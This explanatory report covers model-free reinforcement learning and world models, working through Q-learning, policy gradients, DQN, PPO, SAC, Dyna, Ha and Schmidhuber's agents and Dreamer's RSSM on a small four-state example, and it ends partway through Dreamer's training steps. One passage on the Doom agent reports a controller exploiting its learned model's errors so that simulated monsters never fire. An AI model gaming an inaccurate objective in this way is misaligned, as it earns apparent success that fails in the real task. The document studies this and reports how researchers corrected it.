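# Model-free deep reinforcement learning agents and why most have no explicit, inspectable world model

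## Policies, values and models of the environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning rule adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks, and researchers have applied it to board games, video games and robot control.

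Most deep reinforcement learning agents are model-free. They learn which actions lead to reward, but they have no component dedicated to predicting what the environment will do next. Other agents have such a component, usually called a world model. A model-free agent might still have learned something similar in another form.

### States, actions and returns

The standard formal description of an environment is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a next state and gives the agent a reward, a single number that can be zero or negative. The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each possible next state s′, given the present state s and action a. For a robot searching for empty cans on a low battery, one such probability is the chance that the battery runs out during the search.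 "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so knowing what happened earlier would not improve the prediction.

A policy is the function by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. It can be a fixed rule or can involve chance. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor gamma per step:

return = r₁ + gamma · r₂ + gamma² · r₃ + …

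With gamma at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes on the next step, 0.9 if it comes a step later, and 0.81 a step after that. With gamma at 0, only the next reward counts.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best possible policy needs nothing else to act well, because it can pick the action with the highest Q-value in every state. Model-free agents that learn Q-values therefore do make predictions, but each prediction is a single number for expected return and does not describe the states the agent will pass through.

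### A four-state environment

A very small environment makes the difference easy to see. The agent starts in state S, where it can go "left" to state L or "right" to state R. The only action in L and R is "forward", which leads to G, where the episode ends. Entering G gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor, gamma, is 0.9.

| State | Action | Next state (probability) | Reward | Q-value |
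|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | left | L (1) | 0 | 0.9 |
| S | right | R (1) | 0 | 0.9 |
| L | forward | G (1) | 1 | 1 |
| R | forward | G (1) | 1 | 1 |

The Q-values at L and R are 1, because "forward" collects the reward immediately. At S, "left" gives no immediate reward but puts the agent one step away from a reward of 1, so its Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.9 for "right". Since the agent has no choice at L or R, these Q-values are the same for every policy, and a policy that always goes left gets the same return as one that chooses left or right with equal probability.

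Anyone who has the "next state" column, the rewards and gamma can calculate the "Q-value" column, as above, but the Q-values alone aren't enough to work out the next states. If "left" led to R and "right" led to L instead, every Q-value would stay the same. The Q-values would also stay the same if "left" led to L half the time and to R the other half.

The two columns also differ in how useful they are when something changes. If entering R now gives a reward of 2, an agent with the transition table can calculate, without moving, that "right" is now worth 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 while "left" is still worth 0.9. An agent that has only the four Q-values could not use this information even if it received it, because nothing it has stored connects "right" with R. It has to go right and collect the new reward before its Q-values can change.

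A table works here because it needs only four rows. Backgammon has something like 10²⁰ positions, too many for a table, and a camera image has even more possible values. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tables with neural networks. A network takes a description of the state and outputs a Q-value for each action or, if it represents the policy directly, a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights. Similar states tend to get similar outputs, so the agent can act sensibly in states it has never encountered.

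Replacing the table with a network makes it hard to know what a model-free agent has learned. With Q-values, everything the agent has learned is visible in the table, and in the example it consists of four numbers that do not determine where any action leads. A network has layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and output, and no designer decides what they encode. A network that learns only to output the last column of the table might compute something equivalent to the "next state" column in the process, or it might not, and its outputs would be the same either way.

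### What counts as a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as any approximation of the transition function with bounded error. For each transition, the model's probability P̂ may differ from the true probability P by at most a stated amount ε. If "left" always leads to L, a model that gives L a probability of 0.95 and R a probability of 0.05 is off by 0.05 for both. The size of ε matters because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1 would admit any model.

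This definition covers where actions lead and leaves out rewards. It also requires predictions only one step ahead. In a Markov environment, these are enough to forecast the course of events under any policy, because one can feed the model's outputs back into it. For example, from S, "left" gives L, and from L, "forward" gives G. A sequence of steps predicted in this way is called a rollout. If the model is imperfect, errors can build up along the rollout.

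Many authors use "world model" in other senses. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, reports that the meaning varies between research communities. In computer vision, a world model is often a generator of video or three-dimensional scenes. A vision researcher may judge it by how faithful its frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher will ask whether it improves performance on a task. Papers can therefore report strong progress that nobody can compare. The survey describes the core idea as this section does, as predicting the next state from a given state and action.

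"World model" can also mean an encoding of how things are now, and this usage causes the most trouble for the present subject. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) illustrates it with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, which the robot sees through a camera, and the "world model" is the robot's simplified state on a floor plan. Under the paper's definition, a network uses that model if its computation from camera image to motor command passes through the floor-plan state. Further conditions rule out cases where such an encoding is a trivial consequence of the data or the task. The definition is careful and in some respects strict, but it covers only the representation of states, and the paper explicitly leaves the effects of actions to future work.

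Some definitions of "world model" describe what is better called a state representation, an encoding of how things are now that by itself predicts nothing. A network in the four-state environment might have one activation that is high whenever the agent is at L and another that is high whenever it is at R. Those activations would represent the state well, but the network might still contain nothing from which one could work out that "left" leads to L. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) distinguishes the observation (the raw input), the state (the agent's internal representation of the situation) and the dynamics (how the state changes under actions). The transition function belongs to the dynamics.

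There is a case for the broader usage. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes models used to understand the present situation from models used to roll the world forward, and argues that for physical systems understanding should come first. One of its reasons is that a model may capture a compact state that is useful for decisions and still render poor pictures of the future. That seems right, but it is a weak objection to the narrower definition, because a transition function doesn't have to render anything. The "next state" column above, for example, gives predictions without images. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, also prefers a broad definition, which covers an environment's structure, state or dynamics, but points out that a representation alone does not specify how the environment evolves.

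From here on, "world model" means an approximation of the transition function, which can be used to predict the consequences of actions. This report uses the narrow sense because finding out what an agent expects to happen if it turns left requires a model of the dynamics, and evidence that the agent represents its own position doesn't provide one.

### Partial observation and latent states

So far the agent could see which state it was in, but often it can't. In a partially observable environment, the agent's observation may leave out much of the state, so it has to rely on its history, the sequence of observations and actions up to now. Suppose L and R look identical. An agent that has just gone left can still work out that it is at L, but only by combining the remembered action with the fact that "left" leads there. Zhu describes the general procedure for doing this when the transition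 function is known. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates those probabilities with the transition function after each action, and then reweights them by how well each state would explain the new observation. A state representation and a world model are hard to separate here, because a network that reliably tracks a hidden state must have learned something about how states change, although it may not be able to use this to look ahead. In the four-state environment, the agent doesn't need to tell L from R, because "forward" is the right action in both.

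Neural networks usually compress history into a latent state, a vector of numbers that represents the situation and has no meaning assigned in advance. The latent state is part of the agent and need not correspond one to one with the true state of the environment.

### Explicit, implicit and inspectable models

The literature is also inconsistent about which world models are explicit and which are implicit. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a model explicit if the agent learns a transition model that one can query directly to simulate what would follow. It calls a model implicit if the predictive structure lies inside the agent's representations or policy, with no such standalone function. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) instead uses "explicit" for simulators that people program by hand and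 "implicit" for models that a system learns, often with a neural network. A separate network that learns to predict the next state is therefore explicit under the first definition and implicit under the second.

The tutorial's sense fits the question better because the question is whether the agent has a separate part for prediction, regardless of who or what built it. An explicit model, or model module, is a separate part of the agent designated to output predictions for a state and an action. An implicit model is a world model encoded in an agent's policy, values or activations, with no part designated for it.

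A model is inspectable if a person can read its predictions in known terms and check them against the environment. The transition table above is both explicit and inspectable. Its first row gives L as the result of "left" at S, and anyone can try the action and see. A network that takes the vector (0.31, −1.20) and the action "left" and outputs (0.74, 0.05) is also an explicit model, and may be an excellent one, but nobody can say what it predicts until someone works out what the vectors stand for. It may not predict anything of interest. Zhu gives the extreme case of an encoder that turns every history into the same constant vector. Predicting the next latent state is then trivial and always correct, but gives the agent no information.

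*TACIT* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this problem in one small domain. Its system solves mazes by gradually transforming an image of the problem into an image of the solution. Because it works in pixels, a person can look at its intermediate states. The paper calls latent-space models "opaque without extensive probing", but notes that they may compress and generalise better. The visible intermediate states still need interpretation. The paper says only that they may encode partial planning, while its evidence points towards the network processing the maze as a whole.

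Implicit models are harder to inspect than opaque modules in one respect, because they have no designated component to examine or query. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents built on language models, whose partial world models are usually scattered across prompts, network weights, stored data, tools and controlling code, which makes them hard to inspect and update. An implicit model can still become inspectable if someone finds a way to extract it, for instance by reconstructing a table of transition probabilities from the agent's behaviour.

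### Two questions

Designers usually leave the model module out, although direct access to an agent's world model has several advantages. Richens and colleagues list formal planning, learning from less experience, and predicting the agent's behaviour where safety is at stake, among others. They also give reasons for leaving it out: accurate models of real systems can be extremely hard to learn, and an agent that relies on a model can do no better than the model's accuracy allows.

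A model-free agent may learn a world model even though it has no separate module for one. Richens and colleagues prove that agents competent at a sufficiently wide range of goals must encode a world model, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends their proof. Both papers refer to growing evidence of implicit models in model-free agents. Anyone looking for such a model in a particular agent still can't assume it is there, because an agent in the four-state environment can earn the highest possible return while nothing inside it records where "left" leads.

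## What makes an agent model-free

An agent is model-free if it neither trains its policy nor chooses its actions using a component that predicts what the environment will do next. An agent that does either is model-based. The classification depends on how designers built the agent, not on what its networks have learned, so a model-free agent may still contain an implicit model.

*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) describes a general training loop that distinguishes model-free from model-based agents. The agent takes real steps in the environment and updates its policy or values after each one. It then takes P planning steps, in which it learns from transitions generated by a model. The agent is model-free if P is zero, because it never uses the model, and model-based otherwise. The learning rule alone doesn't determine the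 category, since a model-based agent can learn from real and generated transitions in exactly the same way, as in the older Dyna algorithm. The paper calls the distinction "not fully unambiguous", and several common designs are hard to classify.

### Q-learning

The Q-values of the best possible policy, written Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = r + gamma · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q*(s′, a′)

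The sum runs over every possible next state s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Anyone who knows the rewards and the transition function P can solve this by calculation, a procedure called dynamic programming. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe as an incremental form of dynamic programming, gets to the same values without P. After each real step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent makes one change:

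Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + gamma · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The step size α is a number between 0 and 1, and r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) is the target. The update doesn't contain the transition function because it uses the next state that actually occurred, instead of averaging over all possible next states as the Bellman equation does.

In the four-state environment, suppose that Q(L, forward) has already reached its correct value of 1, that Q(S, left) is still 0, and that the step size is 0.5. When the agent goes left, it gets no reward and arrives at L, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Q(S, left) rises from 0 to 0.45. The next two times the agent goes left from S, the value rises to 0.675 and then to 0.7875, with each update halving the remaining gap.

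The transition probabilities still affect the result because they determine how often each next state occurs. If "left" led to L only 80% of the time and otherwise to a dead end worth nothing, the target would be 0.9 on about four visits in five and 0 on the rest. With a small step size, Q(S, left) would settle near 0.72. The agent would store that number but not the 80%, and an action that always led to a state worth 0.8 would produce the same 0.72.

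Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning converges to the best possible Q-values with probability 1 if the agent stores the values in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and reduces the step size over time in a suitable way. This guarantee does not apply to deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network.

Leaving out P saves a lot of memory. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a Q-table has 10,000 entries and a full transition table has 10 million. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) list this saving as one of the advantages of model-free methods in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, and some theorists define model-free methods by it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the convention that an algorithm is model-free if it needs substantially less memory than the full model would. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*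 (2018) objects that this kind of definition suits tables but gives little insight when an algorithm uses function approximation, as neural networks do. It proposes instead that an algorithm is model-free if it has access to a state only through the values that a set of candidate functions assign to that state and its actions. If every candidate gave L and R the same values, such an algorithm could not tell them apart.

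Neither definition helps much in classifying deep reinforcement learning agents. One relies on the size of a transition table, which has no fixed relation to the size of a network. The other restricts what an algorithm can observe but doesn't address which components the agent has.

### Policy gradients

The other main family of model-free methods adjusts the policy directly. Here the policy is a network that outputs π(a | s), the probability of each action a in state s. The agent completes an episode and then changes the network's weights in this direction:

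Σ (return from this step − baseline) · ∇ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over the steps of the episode. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to change the weights to make the chosen action more likely. The baseline is an estimate of the return the agent usually gets from that state. The update makes an action more likely if the return that followed was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below.

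P drops out of this rule for a different reason. Consider the episode in which the agent goes from S to L to G. Its probability is a product of four terms:

π(left | S) · P(L | S, left) · π(forward | L) · P(G | L, forward)

To improve the policy, the agent needs to know how this probability changes with the network's weights. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The two P terms in that sum have zero gradient with respect to the weights, because retraining the network does not alter the environment. Only the π terms contribute to the gradient, and the agent can calculate those from its own network.

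In the four-state environment, every episode gives a return of 0.9 from S. With a baseline of 0.9, the update at S is zero, so the policy's initial preference between left and right doesn't change.

Many methods train a second network, the critic, to supply the baseline. The critic predicts returns rather than states, so adding one leaves the agent model-free.

### DQN, PPO and SAC

DQN, or deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. DeepMind reported in 2015 that DQN, with the screen image as its input, played 49 Atari games at a level comparable to a professional human games tester. Q-learning with a network tends to be unstable, and DQN adds two remedies. It stores transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive frames are too alike to make good training data. It also calculates its targets with an older copy of the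 network, refreshed only occasionally, so that the targets don't shift with every update. The target is still r + gamma · max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is a state the agent actually reached, now read from the buffer.

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a policy gradient method that OpenAI published in 2017. Plain policy gradient methods use each batch of episodes for only one update, which wastes data. Reusing a batch for several updates can move the policy far from the one that collected it, so PPO compares the new probability of each action with the old one. If a successful action had a probability of 0.5 and the new policy has raised it to 0.6, a ratio of 1.2, that action stops contributing to the update under a typical setting. The ratio compares two versions of the policy, so calculating it doesn't require the transition function either.

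SAC, or soft actor-critic, suits continuous actions such as motor torques, where the agent can't list every action and pick the one with the highest Q-value. Instead, it trains a policy network to favor actions with high Q-values, as estimated by its Q-networks. It also adds a bonus to the return for randomness in the policy, which keeps the agent exploring. To compute targets for its Q-networks, SAC takes the next state from a replay buffer and the next action from the current policy.

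All three algorithms use real transitions where a planner would use P. They need the environment to keep supplying those transitions, and their only separate record of how it behaves is the raw data in the buffer.

### The moved-reward test

The two kinds of agent respond differently when rewards change, as the earlier example of a larger reward at R showed. Suppose instead that entering L now gives 1 and entering G gives nothing, while every action still leads where it did before. An agent with the transition table can calculate at once that "left" is now worth 1 and "right" is worth 0.

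The table below follows a Q-learner with a step size of 0.5 that goes right whenever the two Q-values at S are equal.

| | Q(S, left) | Q(S, right) | Q(L, forward) | Q(R, forward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| After episode 1 (right) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 (right) | 0.9 | 0.675 | 1 | 0.25 |
| After episode 3 (left) | 1.4 | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
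| Correct values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In episode 1 the agent finds no reward at G, but this lowers only Q(R, forward). Q(S, right) falls an episode later, when the agent passes through R again. In episode 3 the agent goes left, and Q(S, left) overshoots to 1.4 because the target adds the new reward for entering L to the outdated value of going forward from L. From then on the agent chooses correctly, although its values take many more episodes to settle. *Is Q-Learning Provably Efficient?* (Rastogi, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2020) states more generally that model-based methods handle changing goals more efficiently because they don't need "personal experience" with every state and action.

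Neuroscientists use tests of this type to detect model-based behaviour in people and rodents. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) adapts the idea for artificial agents and calls it Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two end points, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. Once the agent has learned to head for the first, the researchers cut that end point's reward from 4 to 1. They then start the agent only in a small area around it that the agent can't leave, so the agent can discover the cut but can't practise going anywhere else. Finally, they start the agent midway between the two end points and measure how much further training it needs before it reliably heads for the one worth 2.

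On a grid of 25 by 4 squares, Q-learning had a regret of 39.52, which is roughly the number of training steps lost, in thousands. An agent that learned a transition table and fully recalculated its values from it had a regret of 0.00. Its regret stayed at 0.00 when its model learned ten times more slowly, and when an irrelevant variable made the state space five times larger. The test therefore seems to detect the use of a model rather than general speed of learning, as intended.

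Having a model is not enough to pass the test. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried models that predict several steps ahead without taking the intermediate actions as input. Such a model has to assume that the agent will keep behaving as it did during training. In a simpler planner, a one-step model had a regret of 1.68 and a five-step model had 34.77, nearly as bad as Q-learning. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) compared three model-based methods on a grid and found that only one adapted. The other two did worse than a model-free method that kept walking to the reduced reward, because they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Well-known deep model-based agents, including a version of Dreamer, also adapted poorly.

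One cause is the replay buffer. A model trained on a large buffer keeps learning from records of the old reward, while one trained on a small buffer forgets the rest of the environment. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) deleted old records only when they were close to new ones, and the same kinds of agent adapted much better. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no model.

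Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also claim that an agent can't pass the moved-reward test without an internal world model. This may be true if implicit models count, but an agent can pass without a model module. Suppose designers train a Q-network on thousands of versions of the four-state environment, with the location of the reward as an extra input. When the reward moves to L, the agent goes left at once, though it has no such module. As van Seijen and colleagues point out, very different internal processes can generate similar behaviour. The test is informative about an agent whose training and inputs are known, such as a plain Q-learner, but it can't replace examining how the agent is built.

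### Borderline cases

A replay buffer looks a lot like a model. If DQN's buffer contains the record "at S, went left, reward 0, arrived at L", looking up S and "left" gives L, as it would in a transition table. Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that a perfect model would produce exactly the same updates as replay if the agent queried it only about situations it had already been in. In one of their small grid worlds, Q-learning with replay and Dyna with a learned model benefited to a similar degree from extra updates per real step. The resemblance extends to the moved-reward test, because if someone corrected the rewards in the stored records, a Q-learner could replay them until its values were right, without taking a step.

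Even so, DQN is model-free by the definition used here. The buffer stores only what has happened, so it can't predict the results of anything the agent hasn't tried. In a rich environment, the buffer will rarely contain the agent's present state, so the agent can't use the buffer to look ahead. Van Hasselt and colleagues say that DQN fits their model-based loop only if one stretches the definition of "model". The classification could differ under the memory-based definition in a tabular problem, since a buffer that keeps every transition will eventually take more memory than the transition table.

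A recurrent network carries some of its activations from one step to the next, so an agent that can't tell L from R by sight can remember having gone left. This memory encodes the present situation but has no designated output for predicting the next one, so the agent is model-free. It may well still contain an implicit model, and researchers have looked for one in a recurrent agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

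Other agents, such as MR.Q, have a component that predicts the next latent state, but they use it only during training. The prediction error serves as an auxiliary loss, which trains the network to produce latent states that capture how the environment changes. The agent never feeds the predictions back in to make a rollout, learns from predicted transitions, or compares actions by their predicted results. Deleting the predictor after training would not change the agent's behaviour. Such agents count as model-free under the test, since the predictions themselves neither choose actions nor serve as experience for the policy. This is a judgement call, though, because the predictor does influence what the policy learns. Van Seijen and colleagues instead count improving the representation of an otherwise model-free algorithm as one of the three main ways in which model-based methods use a model.

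The successor representation is harder still. For each state and action, it gives the number of times the agent can expect to enter each other state from then on, with later visits discounted by gamma. For the two actions at S, the entries are:

| Action at S | L | R | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| right | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

To get a Q-value, the agent multiplies each entry by the reward for entering that state and adds up the results. With the reward at G, both actions have a Q-value of 0.9. Once the reward moves to L, "left" has a value of 1 and "right" a value of 0, so an agent that knows the new rewards passes the test immediately. Yet the agent can learn the entries from sampled transitions, without P, using an update much like the Q-learning rule.

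The entries depend on the policy, a weakness they share with the five-step model. Suppose L had a second action, "jump", which led to a new state H, and the agent stopped using it because H held no reward. The entry for H in the "left" row would then be 0. If a reward later appeared at H, the agent at S would calculate that going left earns nothing, whereas an agent with the transition table would find the route through L.

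Unlike Q-values, the rows above show where "left" leads, and with gamma at 0 they would be the transition function itself. With gamma above 0, each entry combines visits at different times, and no component outputs the next state. The agent is therefore model-free under a strict reading of the test, but the label carries very little information here. Van Seijen and colleagues warn that designers can vary the two modes of learning until a binary label stops being useful, and the successor representation is a good example.

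AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is model-based, although it doesn't learn its model. Its designers supply the rules of the game, which serve as the model. Before each move, AlphaZero runs a tree search, using the rules to work out the positions that possible moves would lead to and a neural network to evaluate them. The search results determine its next move and also serve as training targets for its policy, so it uses predictions in both of the ways the test covers.

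*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes the first stage of model-based learning as estimating the transition function from data. AlphaZero doesn't do this, so it would not count as model-based under a definition that requires that stage. Its model is the rules of chess, which anyone can read, but reading them reveals nothing about what the network has learned.

DQN also trains inside a program that contains the exact rules of its environment, the Atari emulator, but it can only play the game. It can't use the emulator to check what would happen if it moved left before choosing whether to move left or right.

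## Architectures with a separate model module

A model module lets an agent predict the result of an action without taking it. Designers can use the module during training to generate extra experience for the policy, or at decision time to compare possible actions. They also have to choose what the module predicts and which loss trains it. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces, so it determines what the module has to get right. Some modules have to reproduce whole images, while others only have to predict rewards and values accurately.

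### Dyna

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces learned world models to two origins in 1990. One is Dyna, which Richard Sutton designed to combine trial and error with planning. Its model takes a state and an action and outputs the next state and the reward. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested Dyna on mazes small enough for a table to hold the model. The agent records the result of each real step in the table, so the model needs no neural network or training loss.

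The agent then takes k hypothetical steps. In each step, it picks a state, chooses an action, looks up the result in the model, and updates its values with the same rule it uses for real experience.

Suppose a Q-learner in the four-state environment starts with every Q-value at 0, has a step size of 0.5, and goes left in its first episode. It finds the reward at G, so Q(L, forward) rises to 0.5. Q(S, left) is still 0, because the agent updated it before finding the reward. A Dyna agent can now rehearse both steps in its model. Rehearsing "forward" from L and then "left" from S raises the two values to 0.75 and 0.34, and repeating this raises them to 0.88 and 0.56. A plain Q-learner would have to go left from S again before Q(S, left) changed.

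In a maze of 6 by 9 squares, Sutton compared agents that took 0, 10 and 100 hypothetical steps for each real one. With 100, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip from start to goal. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without planning had learned only the last step before the goal, because it learned one more step per trip. The agent with 100 hypothetical steps had already worked out what to do in much of the maze.

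Dyna uses its model only in training. Sutton's overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, describes execution as "fully reactive", meaning that the agent does no planning between perceiving a state and acting in it. The agent instead acts on values that planning has already changed.

A learned model can be wrong, and planning with a wrong model doesn't correct it. In one experiment, Sutton opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps. The agents' models didn't include it, so hypothetical steps kept confirming the long route, and two of the three versions of Dyna never found the shorter one. Dyna-Q+, the version that found it, adds a bonus for actions the agent has not tried for a long time. The bonus grows with the square root of the number of steps since the last attempt. It leads the agent to retry those actions from time to time and so check its model, but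 the agent loses some reward by doing this when nothing has changed.

### Ha and Schmidhuber's "World Models"

Sutton's table requires states that the agent can list and recognise, which camera images don't provide. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent for image-based games from three networks, which they call V, M and C.

V (for vision) compresses each video frame into a short vector z, which has 32 numbers in a car-racing game and 64 in a version of the shooter Doom. V is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images by reconstructing them from their compressed versions. Its loss measures the difference between the original frame and the reconstruction.

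M (for memory) is a recurrent network that predicts the next z from the current z, the action, and its own hidden state h, which carries information forward from earlier steps. It outputs a probability distribution, and training increases the probability it gives to the z that actually came next. The distribution is a mixture of several bell curves because some events in games, such as a monster shooting, either happen or don't, and a single bell curve would tend to predict something in between.

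The controller, C, maps z and h to an action with a single linear layer. In the racing game it has 867 parameters, compared with 4.3 million for V and 422,000 for M. Ha and Schmidhuber kept C small because reward gives little information about which of a network's weights contributed to it. They put nearly all the parameters into V and M, which can learn from recorded frames without any reward. They first collected 10,000 episodes of random play, then trained V on the frames and M on the compressed frames and actions. They trained C last, with an evolutionary algorithm that tries many settings of the weights and shifts towards those that score best.

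In the racing game, C learned by driving on the real track. With only z as its input, it scored 632 on average and wobbled on sharp corners. Adding h raised the average to 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the task. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to h containing information about the future, which lets the agent react well without planning ahead. In the pseudocode in the conference version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), C chooses its action before M processes it, so h can't help C compare the results of different actions. Some of the improvement may also come from memory rather than prediction, because h summarises earlier frames.

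The racing agent counts as model-free under the test in the previous section. C learns from real episodes and uses M only as a source of useful inputs. C never receives M's prediction of the next frame, so removing M's output layer after training would not change how the agent drives.

The Doom agent is clearly model-based. Its task is to dodge fireballs for as long as possible, and here M also predicts whether the agent will die on the next step, so M can stand in for the game. C chooses an action, M samples the next z, and C responds to it, without any images. Ha and Schmidhuber trained C entirely inside M and then moved it to the real game, where it survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to solve the task.

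Early versions went wrong in an instructive way. C found ways of moving that prevented the monsters in M from ever firing, which worked only because M was inaccurate. C could also see h, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal memory of the game engine. Their remedy was to make M less predictable. A setting called the temperature controls how much randomness goes into sampling the next z, and they trained a controller at each of several temperatures:

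| Temperature | Survival inside M (time steps) | Survival in the real game (time steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, M almost never sampled the outcome in which a monster fires, so nearly any policy survived to the limit of 2,100 steps. The resulting controller averaged 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play, which averaged 210. Results vary a lot between episodes (the standard deviation at a temperature of 1.15 is 556), but this drop is far too large to be noise. Every design that optimises against a learned model has this problem, because optimisation favours high predicted returns whether or not the predictions are right.

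Random play was enough to train M in these two games. In a harder environment, it would reach only a small part of the environment, so Ha and Schmidhuber propose a loop in which the agent collects new data with its current policy, retrains M on that data, and then improves the policy.

### The recurrent state-space model

The Dreamer agents train in a loop of this kind. Their model module, the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), comes from PlaNet, an earlier agent designed to control simulated robots from camera images. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced both in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*.

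The recurrent state-space model (RSSM) splits the latent state into two vectors, a deterministic h and a stochastic z. A model with only a deterministic state always makes the same prediction from the same history and action, so it can't represent several possible futures, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes. A model that samples its whole state at each step has trouble retaining information over many steps. In the PlaNet experiments, good planning needed both parts.

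Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, write the version in DreamerV3 as six components. Here x is the observation, a is the action, r is the reward, c records whether the episode continues, and "~" means that the agent samples from a distribution:

- Sequence model: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Encoder (the posterior): zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- Dynamics predictor (the prior): ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
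- Reward head: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Continue head: ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Decoder: x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The sequence model updates h from the previous state and action. The prior then predicts z from h alone, while the posterior also uses the new observation. Suppose "left" leads from S to L 80% of the time and to a dead end otherwise. After the agent goes left from S, an accurate prior gives 80% probability to the z that represents L and 20% to the z that represents the dead end. Once the agent observes where it is, the posterior gives nearly 100% to the correct z. Together, the sequence model and the prior serve as a transition function that predicts latent states instead of environment states.

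Training adds up three losses:

- The prediction loss measures how well the decoder, reward head and continue head reproduce what the agent actually observed.
- The dynamics loss moves the prior towards the posterior, so that the module learns to predict the latent state it will infer once it sees the next observation.
- The representation loss, with a tenth of the weight, moves the posterior towards the prior, which favours latent states that are easy to predict.

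The dynamics and representation losses would both be zero if z were always the same constant vector. The prediction loss prevents this, because the decoder can't reconstruct different images from a constant. As a further safeguard, DreamerV3 ignores these two losses whenever they fall below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

The cutoff can make the predicted probabilities less accurate. When the posterior is certain, the dynamics loss is −ln of the prior probability of what happened. With the 80/20 prior, that is 0.22 when the agent reaches L and 1.61 when it reaches the dead end. Only the second exceeds 1, so only visits to the dead end would change the prior, raising the dead end's probability from the correct 20% to about 37%. This calculation assumes that z encodes only this one distinction. The effect is harder to predict for a real latent state, which encodes far more, but a low dynamics loss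 doesn't guarantee correct probabilities.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* gives a general template for a world model with almost the same parts (a recurrent update, an encoder, latent dynamics and a decoder). The template fits the Dreamer agents well, but MuZero and TD-MPC2, described below, have no decoder.

### Planning in PlaNet, imagination in Dreamer

PlaNet has no policy network and instead uses its model to plan each action at decision time. At every step, it samples many action sequences, rolls each one forward in latent space, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then samples new sequences close to the best ones and repeats the process several times. It takes the first action of the resulting plan, receives a new observation, and plans again from scratch. Planning doesn't use the decoder, because the reward head works directly on latent states.

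Dreamer uses the same kind of module for training instead. It has a policy network, called the actor, and a critic that estimates returns. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent takes an observation from its replay buffer and encodes it as a latent state.
2. The actor chooses an action, the sequence model computes the next h, and the prior samples the next z without any observation.
3. The reward and continue heads predict the reward and whether the episode goes on.
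4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the imagined rollout reaches the prediction horizon of 16 steps.
5. The critic estimates the return beyond that point, and the actor and critic update their weights.

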